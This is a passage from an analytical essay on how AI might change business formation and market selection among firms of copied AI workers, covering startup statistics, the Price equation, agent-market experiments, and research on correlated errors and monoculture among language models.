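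The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) counts places of work instead. Employers opened 323,000 in the first quarter of 2026, or 3.4% of the total, and openings over the last four quarters add up to about 14%. This rate is higher partly because it includes new branches of existing firms. Axtell cites an older estimate of about 100,000 new employers a month, which would be roughly 20% a year. So 10% is a reasonable round number for an example, but not a precise measurement.

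Applications to start businesses have grown much faster than the number of employers. *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports 501,609 applications in October 2026. The monthly average since January 2025 was about 70% higher than in 2018 and 2019. But only 6.8% of October's applicants planned to pay wages. The Census Bureau expected 27,867 of the applications, or 5.6%, to lead to businesses with employees within four quarters. The average since 2005 is 10.2%, according to the comparison website Finder.

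The two figures can also change by very different amounts in the same month. In July, the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) showed applications rising by 8.1% and projected employers by only 0.7%. Counting applications as new firms would make the current boom look far larger than it is.

Growth in projected employers also looks weaker over a longer period. FRED's monthly figures add up to about 345,000 in 2006, 258,000 in 2019 and 333,000 in 2021. The 2025 total was 35% higher than in 2019 but only 1% higher than in 2006, even though the population had grown a good deal.

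### Is AI causing the increase?

Duprey thinks AI is the most likely cause of the boom in one-person businesses. A founder who once paid a web developer, a copywriter and an advertising agency can now get first drafts of that work for a monthly subscription. He also suggests that people with jobs feel insecure and want a second income, which could have raised business applications even without AI.

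The largest jump in business applications came too early for AI to explain it. Finney, in *Census Bureau Business Formation Statistics*, notes that monthly applications passed 400,000 in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The monthly average has been above that level in every year since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a similar jump in the rate of new workplaces, from about 3% a quarter before the pandemic to 4.3% in late 2021, though the rate has since fallen to 3.4%.

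AI is a more plausible explanation for the later rise in applications. Finney's monthly average rises from 425,000 in 2022 to 483,000 in the first four months of 2026. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) reports an analysis by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which found that applications since ChatGPT's release had grown fastest in the industries most exposed to AI. This suggests that AI contributed, but many of those industries are also easy to enter from home with a laptop, so remote work and online selling could have helped them.

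*New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million more workplaces than the Census Bureau by 2023. Much of the gap came from employers who provide care for elderly and disabled people, which only the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes. Growth in its count may therefore reflect an ageing population as well as new technology.

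The best evidence that AI leads to more new firms comes from China. In *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), Cai, Gu and colleagues studied more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into areas of about five square kilometres and compared areas where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other areas in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release.

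Areas with AI patents each gained about five extra new firms per quarter, or about 51,000 a quarter across the country, which was 6% of all new firms. The whole increase came from small firms, while fewer larger firms were founded. The new firms had fewer founders and shareholders, and more of them were started by people who had not recently founded a business. Areas with many patents in other fields had no comparable surge, which makes it less likely that inventive places were simply doing better.

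OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so any effect must have come through Chinese models, unofficial access or general excitement about AI. Some founders may have registered in an area known for AI instead of a neighbouring one, which would exaggerate the national increase. Even if the estimate is right, a 6% increase in foundings would only raise the rate from 9.4% a year to about 10%. The finding is useful evidence that cheaper skills encourage small firms, but it is of little use for predicting what would happen in an economy that doubles every month.

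### Are large firms gaining?

American employment has recently shifted towards large firms. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, firms with at least 250 employees added 255,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026, while firms with fewer than 50 lost 67,000. Over the five quarters ending in March, the large firms added 458,000 jobs and the small ones about 4,000. Large firms employ roughly twice as many people, but that explains only a little of the gap.

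These figures fit the forecast of larger firms, but they do not show that AI caused the shift. The results also vary a lot. In the last quarter of 2025, small firms added more jobs than large ones. Job counts are also a poor measure of market share. A ten-person design company that doubled its sales by using AI agents instead of hiring would take business from larger rivals without adding any jobs.

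Job figures would be even less useful for tracking Patel's firms. The small-business advisory group SCORE reports that 81% of America's 32.5 million small businesses have no employees. Most of these are people working for themselves, but a company with a million AI engineers and no human staff would also have no payroll, so the Census Bureau would leave it out of its count of new employers. Researchers looking for the first AI firms would have to search for companies with large sales, large computing bills and almost no wages.

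## How strongly would markets select among firms of copies?

An industry improves if its better firms take business from worse ones, and if the branches and new firms they start are as good as they are. Opening many firms isn't enough. Hanson expects firms that copy productive teams to displace weaker ones rapidly, and Caplan agrees. In a passage Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson adds that less product variety would help good ideas spread through the economy. Caplan expects more variety, because humans made rich by emulations' work would travel and keep several homes.

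Patel thinks the change would be even larger. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he calls the ability to evolve the "most profound difference" between AI firms and human ones, because successful AI firms could serve as templates for new ones. He compares human firms to bacteria, which have barely changed in three billion years, and AI firms to the complex cells from which animals evolved.

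The comparison with bacteria doesn't entirely help Patel's case. Branwen, whose essay Patel relies on, uses bacteria as an example of the very accurate copying that firms cannot do. If bacteria have barely changed despite copying themselves this way, accurate copying is not enough to produce anything new.

### Why human firms evolve so little

Human firms vary and compete, but Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that they cannot replicate themselves. A new division may lack whatever made its parent successful, and a company bought by a good firm tends to keep its old habits. A firm may even fail to replicate itself over time, growing slower and more bureaucratic as its founders leave.

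He concludes that, apart from gains due to new technology, the average firm is hardly more efficient than it was 50 years ago. He gives no measurements, and this would be hard to measure because firms often have to change how they are managed to use a new technology. Restaurant chains are a partial exception to his argument. They copy menus, layouts and training well enough to spread across whole countries, even though each kitchen has a different cook.

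Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar but more quantitative argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive cannot split in two. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over only about four generations before they fade. DNA copying makes roughly one mistake per 100 million letters in each generation, so the effects of selection on DNA can accumulate over millions of generations.

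Selection also takes time. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, while firms have had ten generations at most. If AI firms could reproduce once a month, 768 generations would take 64 years. A firm with a much larger advantage could spread far sooner.

He compares bankruptcy to the death of stars. Astronomers see more long-lived stars than short-lived ones because the short-lived ones have died, but this doesn't make the next stars last longer. Bankruptcy similarly removes less competent firms without making new firms more competent. He thinks the complex features of firms come mostly from the people who design them, and that bankruptcy only removes some of the bad designs.

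One reader of his post objected that a single round of selection can have large effects if the successful type already exists. This is a good point about copied firms, because if one accounting firm in 1,000 already has an excellent way of working, copying could spread it across the industry without anything new evolving. Another reader noted that firms copy good ideas from one another without reproducing. A third replied that this happens less than people think, since few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after decades of effort by W. Edwards Deming and others.

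### The Price equation

The Price equation separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as a firm's productivity, and w is fitness, which for firms can mean the number in the next round for each firm now. On the left, w̄ is average fitness and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if firms with more of the trait also multiply faster. In the last term, Δz is the average difference in the trait between a firm and its successors, and E is the average over all the original firms, with changes counting for more in firms that leave more successors. Yudkowsky's post gives only the covariance part and mentions that a correction is sometimes necessary.

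Suppose an industry has 100 slow firms with a productivity of 1.0 and 100 fast ones with a productivity of 1.2, so the average is 1.10. Over the next few years no firm closes, the slow firms start no new ones, and the fast firms start 50. The fitness of the slow firms is 1.0, that of the fast firms is 1.5, and the average is 1.25. The covariance is the average of fitness times productivity, minus the product of the two averages:

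(1.0 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 1.2) / 2 − 1.25 × 1.10 = 0.025

If the new firms are exact copies of their parents, the last term is zero and average productivity rises by 0.025 / 1.25 = 0.02, to 1.12.

Now suppose each new firm falls halfway back to the old average, to 1.15. The 50 new firms lose 0.05 each, or 2.5 in total. Dividing that by the original 200 firms gives a last term of −0.0125. Average productivity then rises by (0.025 − 0.0125) / 1.25 = 0.01, to only 1.11.

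Selection intensity is 0.2 in both cases. The standard deviation of productivity is 0.1 at the start, so selection raises the average by 0.02 before any loss in copying. Better copying lets the industry keep more of that gain, but it doesn't make selection stronger.

Copying could also strengthen selection by letting good firms expand faster. If the fast firms start 100 new firms in the same period because they no longer have to train staff, selection intensity rises from 0.2 to 0.33. With exact copies, the average reaches 1.13. Hanson's prediction that better firms would rapidly displace weaker ones is mainly about this effect, while Branwen and Yudkowsky focus mainly on how much of the gain survives.

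Selection also weakens over time because it reduces the differences between firms. If the fast firms keep multiplying at the original rate and all the copies are exact, 98% of firms are fast after ten rounds. By then, average productivity is almost 1.20 and selection intensity has fallen to about 0.04. The average cannot exceed 1.20 unless some firm finds a better way of working.

### How strongly do markets select among human firms?

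The differences between real firms are larger than in this example. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. It cites ratios of more than five for China and India.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) gives more recent figures. In the average American manufacturing industry in 2021, a workplace at the 75th percentile of productivity produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th. Part of that gap exists because some factories have more machinery per worker. With all inputs counted, the ratio was about 1.7, up from 1.6 in 1987.

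Raising every factory to the 90th percentile of productivity would bring a large gain, but only once. If Syverson's figures follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factory at that level makes about a third more than the average one from the same inputs. An economy growing 3% a year takes about ten years to grow by a third, while one doubling every month, as in Hanson's book, would take less than two weeks. Selection among existing firms could therefore explain only a tiny part of such rapid growth, and firms would have to keep inventing better methods to sustain it.

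Productive firms also tend to lose their lead. Syverson reports that a producer keeps, on average, 60 to 80% of its advantage from one year to the next. At 70%, about half the lead is gone after two years. Measurement error probably exaggerates the decline, and Syverson emphasises how long the gaps last. Still, the figures give some support to Branwen's suspicion that firms struggle to replicate even themselves.

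Syverson also found that more productive businesses are more likely to survive, a result that holds in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. It is less clear that the most productive survivors take much business from the rest.

Suppose two bakeries have equal numbers of workers. One makes 100 loaves per worker and the other makes 120, so the average is 110. The average could rise to 112 without selection if each bakery learns to make two more loaves per worker. Selection could also raise it to 112 by increasing the more productive bakery's share of the workers from 50% to 60%.

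In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues separated these two kinds of change for about 36,000 manufacturing firms, mostly between 2000 and 2007. Almost all the productivity growth came from firms improving themselves. In the median industry, shifts between firms accounted for 10% of growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1%, which means that workers moved, on balance, towards less productive firms.

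The figures varied widely within each country. Shifts between firms accounted for 57% of the growth in French textiles, but their contribution to textiles was negative in every other country studied. Dosi and colleagues had expected stronger selection in Britain and the United States, where markets are less regulated, but did not find it.

In the same study, productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth in the median industry. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms that were already more efficient than their rivals, but were not improving, grew hardly any faster.

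We can use these results to make a rough estimate of selection intensity. It equals the correlation between the trait and growth, multiplied by the standard deviation of growth divided by average growth. In the example with 200 firms, the correlation is 1 and the ratio is 0.25 / 1.25, so the intensity is 0.2. The figures from Dosi and colleagues imply about 0.09 a year for France and 0.15 for Britain if the trait is mainly a recent change in productivity, but close to zero if it is lasting efficiency. Even 0.09 and 0.15 may be too high, because a big order often raises a firm's sales and its output per worker in the same year.

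This study leaves out new firms and closures because its data did not show whether a firm had closed or had just stopped reporting. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, found that entry and exit contribute more to productivity growth than their size would suggest, especially over longer periods. They also warn that the measured effect of moving work between firms depends on the period, the industry and the method of calculation. Overall, the evidence suggests that markets are fairly good at removing the worst firms but much worse at making the best ones grow.

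Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, reports that efficient Italian and French industrial firms earned persistently higher profits but grew little faster than others, if at all. One possible reason is that good firms struggle to find more good workers. A baker with an excellent, profitable shop may not open a second one because she cannot find another manager as good as she is. She probably would open it if she could copy herself.

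The owner of an efficient bakery may stay small for reasons other than a shortage of good workers. She may like having one shop, her bank may refuse to lend, or people across town may prefer their own bakery. Copying workers would help with none of these. The evidence doesn't show how often a shortage of good workers holds back efficient firms, so it is consistent with Hanson's prediction but gives it little direct support.

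Selection has also weakened in the United States, according to research by Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda. Marginal Revolution's *Lower responsiveness to change is part of America’s productivity problem* (2018) quotes their finding that productive firms have added jobs less readily since 2000. Among young high-tech firms, this response to productivity was half its 1990s peak in manufacturing and two thirds of its peak across the whole economy.

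Productivity gaps widened at the same time. Wide gaps can persist because weak firms stay in business, so they are poor evidence of strong selection. Some economists offer the more hopeful explanation that gaps widen while firms experiment with a new technology, then narrow when the unsuccessful firms close. An economy of copied workers might go through a similar period while firms worked out which teams to copy.

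### What if every firm can rent the same worker?

Copying could also make firms more alike. In the example with 200 firms, suppose that most of the fast firms' lead comes from better workers, and that the slow firms can now rent copies of those workers. The slow firms' productivity rises from 1.0 to 1.18, and the industry average rises to 1.19 without any firm displacing another. This gain is much larger than the rise to 1.12 from selection, but it leaves far smaller productivity differences between firms for selection to act on.

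Yudkowsky made a similar point about nanodevices, tiny machines that would build copies of themselves. Their designers could encrypt the building instructions so that any copying error would scramble them completely. Every working machine would then have the same instructions, so even fierce competition would lead to very little evolution. The owner of an AI worker could likewise check every copy against the original file.

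The remaining strength of selection depends partly on how readily customers switch to a firm that is only slightly better. If they switch readily, the fast firms may still grow by a factor of 1.5. If the growth advantage shrinks along with the productivity gap, the factor is only 1.05.

| Situation | Average productivity before | Average after one round | Selection intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, exact copying | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.2 |
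| Large gap, new firms lose half their lead | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.2 |
| Small gap, customers switch readily | 1.19 | 1.192 | 0.2 |
| Small gap, growth advantage shrinks too | 1.19 | 1.1902 | 0.02 |

Nearly identical firms can compete fiercely while their industry improves very little. Many firms might lose their customers to rivals that were only 2% better, so bankruptcies alone would be a misleading measure of how much the industry gained.

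Evidence from human firms suggests that equal access to workers would leave most of the productivity differences between firms in place. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, studied eight Danish industries and found that a firm at the 90th percentile of productivity was 3.27 times as productive as one at the 10th. After they accounted for workers' schooling, experience, time with the firm and similar measures, the ratio was still 2.68.

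These measures probably miss much of what makes workers valuable. Two engineers with the same degree and ten years' experience can differ enormously, and a firm of copies could put the better one in every post. It could copy her manager too, so Patel's firms might be more alike than the Danish figures suggest. But the study is still a good reason not to assume that firms with the same workers would perform equally well.

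Two insurers that rent the same AI staff could still have different data. If one has 40 years of flood claims and the other has five, the first can price flood insurance more accurately. They could also follow different strategies, with one selling cheap policies to students and the other insuring expensive houses. A third insurer might lack the capital to survive a bad year, even if its staff and prices are as good as its competitors'.

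Luck would matter more as differences in skill between firms shrank. If a storm bankrupts the insurer that happened to have the most customers on one stretch of coast, its rivals grow without being any better. This widens the differences in fitness but doesn't add to the covariance between fitness and skill, so copying the survivors would bring no improvement.

How alike the firms become also depends on who can rent the best workers. Markets would select least on labour quality where everyone has access to good open-weight models, and most where a developer keeps a much better model for its own businesses.

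### Firms that learn instead of dying

Dosi and colleagues found that firms improve mainly by changing themselves. AI firms may do the same, because selection is a wasteful way to learn. Branwen compares two ways of training software to play Atari games. An evolutionary method tries thousands of slightly different programs and uses their scores to produce the next version, without identifying which moves were good. A simple learning method adjusts the program's moves according to whether the game went well. Even this crude method needed only a third to a tenth as many trials, and its advantage was greater on harder problems.

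If a firm found out which of its AI workers' decisions lost money, it could correct every copy without waiting for bankruptcy to remove the mistake. Copying could therefore speed up learning inside firms as much as it speeds up competition between them. Selection might still account for only a tenth of productivity growth, even if productivity grew much faster than it does today.

The two methods can also work together. Branwen describes a DeepMind project in which 30 AI agents learned to play capture the flag, a team video game. Each agent learned quickly from the points it earned during a match. Between matches, the program replaced agents that performed badly with altered versions of better ones. The replacement step mattered because an agent could collect many points and still cause its team to lose.

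Branwen compares a firm's internal measures, such as daily users, to the points in a match, and its profits to the result. Patel expects markets to keep selecting among firms by profit, and to select among their management methods as well. On this view, selection between firms would matter most when a firm had learned the wrong lesson and copied it everywhere.

### A market of AI agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a small market in which AI agents earn money, go bankrupt and are replaced by new ones. Each agent has a fixed bid, a balance of virtual money, and instructions about when to offer help and what to do. All the agents in a population run on the same AI model, whose weights never change. They differ mainly in their instructions.

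At each step of a task, the agents that predict they can help bid for the next turn. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose a search agent pays 2 for the first turn and finds a company's accounts. A calculating agent then pays the search agent 5, works out the answer and receives a reward of 10. The search agent makes a profit of 3 and the calculating agent makes 5. If the search agent had fetched the wrong accounts, the calculating agent would have received no reward and lost the 5 it paid. Over time, agents that pay to work on the wrong accounts go bankrupt, and agents that fetch the wrong accounts lose their buyers.

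Every agent also pays rent, so it cannot survive by doing nothing. The program removes any agent whose balance falls below zero. It creates some new agents by slightly changing the instructions of rich ones, and others by trying to correct the faults of bankrupt ones. The first time a new agent qualifies for an auction, its bid is just above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one chance to act.

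On questions about company finances, the market averaged 52.5%, compared with 45% for a single agent that had all the tools. Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the market to see which mattered. The average fell to 48% without auctions, and to 33.5% when the program stopped making altered copies of rich agents. It fell furthest, to 26%, without the new agents that corrected earlier failures. This fits the Price example, which showed that copying winners helps only a little unless something keeps producing new variation.

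*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that a market of agents went from answering 15.9% of mathematics questions correctly to 57% in its best run, above the 51.9% for a single agent using the same model. But the average run reached only 43.9%, so the single agent usually did better. The market's improvement is still substantial, because its agents could write only about 128 tokens at a time, while the single agent had no such limit.

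Descendants of successful agents sometimes failed. In one chip-design problem, the market created two new versions of a "historian", an agent that summarised earlier attempts, and both went bankrupt. They may have had little to add because the original was already doing the job. A copy of a successful firm could fail for the same reason in a town that needed only one such firm.

When the researchers added the most versatile agent, which had access to all the financial tools, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy. Two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies each. Their narrower instructions helped them do particular parts of the work better. Although the agents ran on identical models, they differed enough for selection to have an effect. Firms that rent the same AI worker might similarly compete through the instructions they give it.

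The experiment is far from a real economy. John notes that the researchers tested only 10 to 17 agents, wrote the rules themselves and did not try to replicate an economy fully. The agents could not raise their bids, borrow money or persuade customers to try a new product. The researchers also plan to compare the market with a stronger model, and with a single model that reasons for longer, using the same amount of computing. Until then, they can't rule out that some of the gain came from using more computing.

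The agents also received a score after each task, while a real firm may wait years to learn whether its work was good. For example, a thousand copied roofing firms could open in a week, but customers might need several winters to find out which firms had built roofs that leak.

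## How alike would the workers be?

Copying a worker also copies his mistakes. If a thousand roofing firms all employed copies of one roofer, their roofs would probably leak in the same place. Copying also adds labor without adding new approaches to the job. The forecasters disagree about how much this matters.

### What the forecasters expect

Hanson conceded in 1994 that sameness could be a handicap in creative work, but he hoped that copies would try hard to differ. In support, he claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart. Even if he is right, twins who choose different clothes and hobbies to set themselves apart can still make the same mistake in a contract.

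Hanson's book predicts that most innovation among emulations would consist of small improvements made during practical work. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan asks why the opposite wouldn't happen, since all the innovators would be copies of a small number of humans.

Likeness among workers seems to hinder rare ideas more than small improvements. If only one person in a million could think of a new kind of engine, about 8,000 people alive today might do so. A few hundred clans would probably include none of them, unless owners had chosen people for that kind of originality. But noticing that a valve sticks in cold weather depends more on being in the right place than on having an unusual mind, and copies would work in many places. Caplan's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that innovation would speed up than to doubt that it would come in small steps.

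In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that population size has long been the key influence on how quickly a society produces ideas. He expects a firm with millions of AI workers to have many more lucky mistakes, experiments and inventions, and every worker could learn what all the others had found out.

Patel's evidence comes from human history, in which larger populations have also had more kinds of people. *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, by Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, lists three influences on innovation: the size and connectedness of a society, how accurately people pass on what they know, and how much their skills, beliefs and methods vary. Patel's firm would have an enormous, well-connected workforce and nearly perfect communication. But too much connection can make people conform. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think variety has the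 most potential to increase innovation, because people can combine different ideas into new ones.

Suppose ten teams are trying to design a better battery, and one gets a promising result with sodium in the first week. If the teams share everything at once, all ten may switch to sodium. If they work separately for six months, one of the others might find something better.

Variety also makes it harder for people to work together. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each person can learn only a limited amount. With ten fields, a person can reach full skill in one or a tenth of full skill in all ten. Specialists know more but have less in common, so they find it harder to coordinate.

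Copies could avoid some of that difficulty. If one copy of an engineer studied law and another studied chemistry, they would still share a vocabulary and a way of explaining things. A clan of copies could therefore acquire varied knowledge fairly easily, though its members might approach problems in the same way.

### Growth with fewer new ideas

Creativity also matters less to Hanson's forecast because an economy that made its workers in factories would depend less on new ideas. In his growth model, an economy with human workers grows by 4.3% a year, but would grow by only 2.2% if general technology stopped improving. Once machines can do the work, the same halt would reduce annual growth only from 45% to 41%.

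But the model's rapid fall in computer prices would itself require much invention. If computer prices stopped falling while other technology kept improving, growth would be about 4%. Hanson's economy would therefore need inventive chip designers, though its lawyers and accountants could be unimaginative.

### Different kinds of likeness

All copies of Dora, the lawyer, have the same origin, but their training differs if one studies tax law and another shipping. Even copies with the same training can have different information, because one may have read a client's emails while another has seen only the contract.

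An employer who wants a second opinion cares most about whether two workers make the same errors. Even workers with different origins can, as when two lawyers who have never met misread a clause in the same way because they learned from the same textbook. Two copies of Dora may still disagree if only one has read the emails, and that one may be right.

### Why numbers do not replace variety

Suppose a bank asks several copies of a surveyor to value a house. Each estimate has a typical error, or standard deviation, of $20,000. Some of the error is unique to each copy, such as misjudging the condition of the kitchen. The rest is shared by all the copies, such as a mistaken belief that the neighbourhood is about to improve. Averaging the estimates cancels out most of the unique errors but leaves the shared one.

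If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, the variance of the average of N estimates is

variance of one estimate × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N

For independent estimates, r is zero and the variance simply falls in proportion to N. The N correlated estimates are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

| Number of copies | Worth at r = 0.01 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
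|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand surveyors reduce the typical error from $20,000 to about $14,100, about the same as two independent surveyors would. A thousand independent surveyors would reduce it to about $630. If the correlation is r, the copies' combined estimate can never be more accurate than that of 1/r independent surveyors, however many copies the bank adds.

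This limit applies only to opinions on the same question. A thousand copies can still appraise a thousand different houses at once, and employers would mostly want them for separate tasks like these. The limit matters more when a firm uses some copies to check others, or when many people rely on the same judgment.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks from the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In another data set, with 349 models and more options per question, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

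Some wrong answers tempt humans too, so not all of this similarity is specific to AI. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors as each other, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent ones.

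A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so a firm that treated their agreement as near-certainty would make many mistakes.

Some of these questions are ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have given defensible answers that most people did not choose. The panel also included older models, such as GPT-4o. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, those errors would be at least as similar to one another.

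People did better on this measure. On three similar tests, Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, so even an unlimited number of people would be worth only about six to twelve independent judges. Three hundred people would nearly reach that limit. For ordinary judgments, a few hundred clans of emulations might therefore be almost as good as billions of different humans. However, owners would probably choose to copy people with similar habits and values, which would raise the correlation.

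Average correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs had implied only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to any of them.

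Multiple-choice tests can make this problem look smaller, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still guess it. When Chen asked models to write their own answers to graduate-level science questions, all of them failed the same 12.7% of the questions.

### Do they have the same ideas?

Many jobs have no single right answer. A company choosing a slogan wants a good one that its rivals have not already used, so its workers could all be competent and still be too alike.

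In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Unrelated answers usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones scored 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

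Different models also resembled one another, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that these scores overstate how alike the answers are. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score far higher than two unrelated answers. One metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief can easily score 0.7. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang's tests. The models do seem to repeat themselves,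 but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

Time was also an unusually favourable example for Jiang's argument. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors on 12 topics, and the answers for time were among the least varied. About 80% of them compared time to a river.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of humans might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write metaphors to test this, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. A study by Wenger and Kenett, which Kim and colleagues quote, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were. This supports Hanson's concession about creative work, although models trained in similar ways are only a rough guide to copies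 of one person.

### When every firm trusts the same judge

Sharing a worker can make a group of firms worse off even if the worker is better than anyone they employed before. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant left on its list.

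Suppose there are three applicants: a star worth 10 to either firm, an ordinary worker worth 1 and an unsuitable one worth 0. A correct ranking puts them in that order, while a mistaken one puts the ordinary worker first, the unsuitable one second and the star last. Each firm's own ranking is correct 70% of the time, and the algorithm's 85%.

| Choice of ranking | Chance that either firm hires the star | Average value of a firm's hire |
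|---|---|---|
| Both firms rank for themselves | 91% | 5.05 |
| Only one firm uses the algorithm | 95.5% | 5.95 with the algorithm, 4.60 without |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 85% | 4.75 |

If each firm ranks candidates itself, they miss the star only when both make a mistake, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they share the algorithm, they miss the star whenever it makes a mistake, which happens 15% of the time. But each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and the average value of their hires falls from 5.05 to 4.75.

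The general proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the person at the top of either list must on average be better than the person in second place. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it has chosen less accurately. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall.

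A good enough algorithm avoids the problem. In the example, sharing the algorithm is beneficial once it is correct more than 91% of the time. An industry would therefore lose most from copying a recruiter who was only somewhat better than the people she replaced.

The losses may also be limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that they are modest when firms can choose freely whether to share an algorithm. In its simulations, a single shared system that combined many independent rankings performed slightly better than each firm using a different algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in another model of hiring and finds no grave risk there. But a combined system works only if its rankings are independent, and evidence suggests that AI models' judgments are much less independent than the number of models implies.

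Kim and colleagues tested some of these ideas with real CVs and job descriptions. In their simulated market, firms made their worst hires when they all used the same model and their best when each used a recent model from a different company. Choosing from a wider range that included weaker models led to worse hires than using only the recent ones, because the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in variety.

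Applicants who received offers did better on average when all the firms used one model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could then choose among them. But other applicants received no offers. In a separate simulation, each of 20 firms used a different model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had judged independently. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, but a good applicant whom one model underrated could not rely on another firm's model to rate them higher.

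### Can owners restore variety?

An owner can easily change copies' instructions to try to make them differ, but the results so far are mixed. Kohli reworded the instructions, listed the possible answers in a different order and made the models' choices more random. None of these changes made the nine judges more independent. Asking them to reason step by step made them slightly less independent, so that the nine were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, down from about 2.2.

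Different instructions help more with creative work. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés, to write as a poet known for startling images, or to predict what most models would write and then do something else. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, so the models may have spread their answers more evenly over much the same ideas.

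Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared giving agents different instructions with running them on different models. Groups of up to 16 agents voted on answers to questions in mathematics, logic, medicine and other subjects. Sixteen identical agents averaged 65%. Matching that score took eight agents with different personas, such as a mathematician and a logician. Four agents running on different models were enough, as were two that differed in both persona and model.

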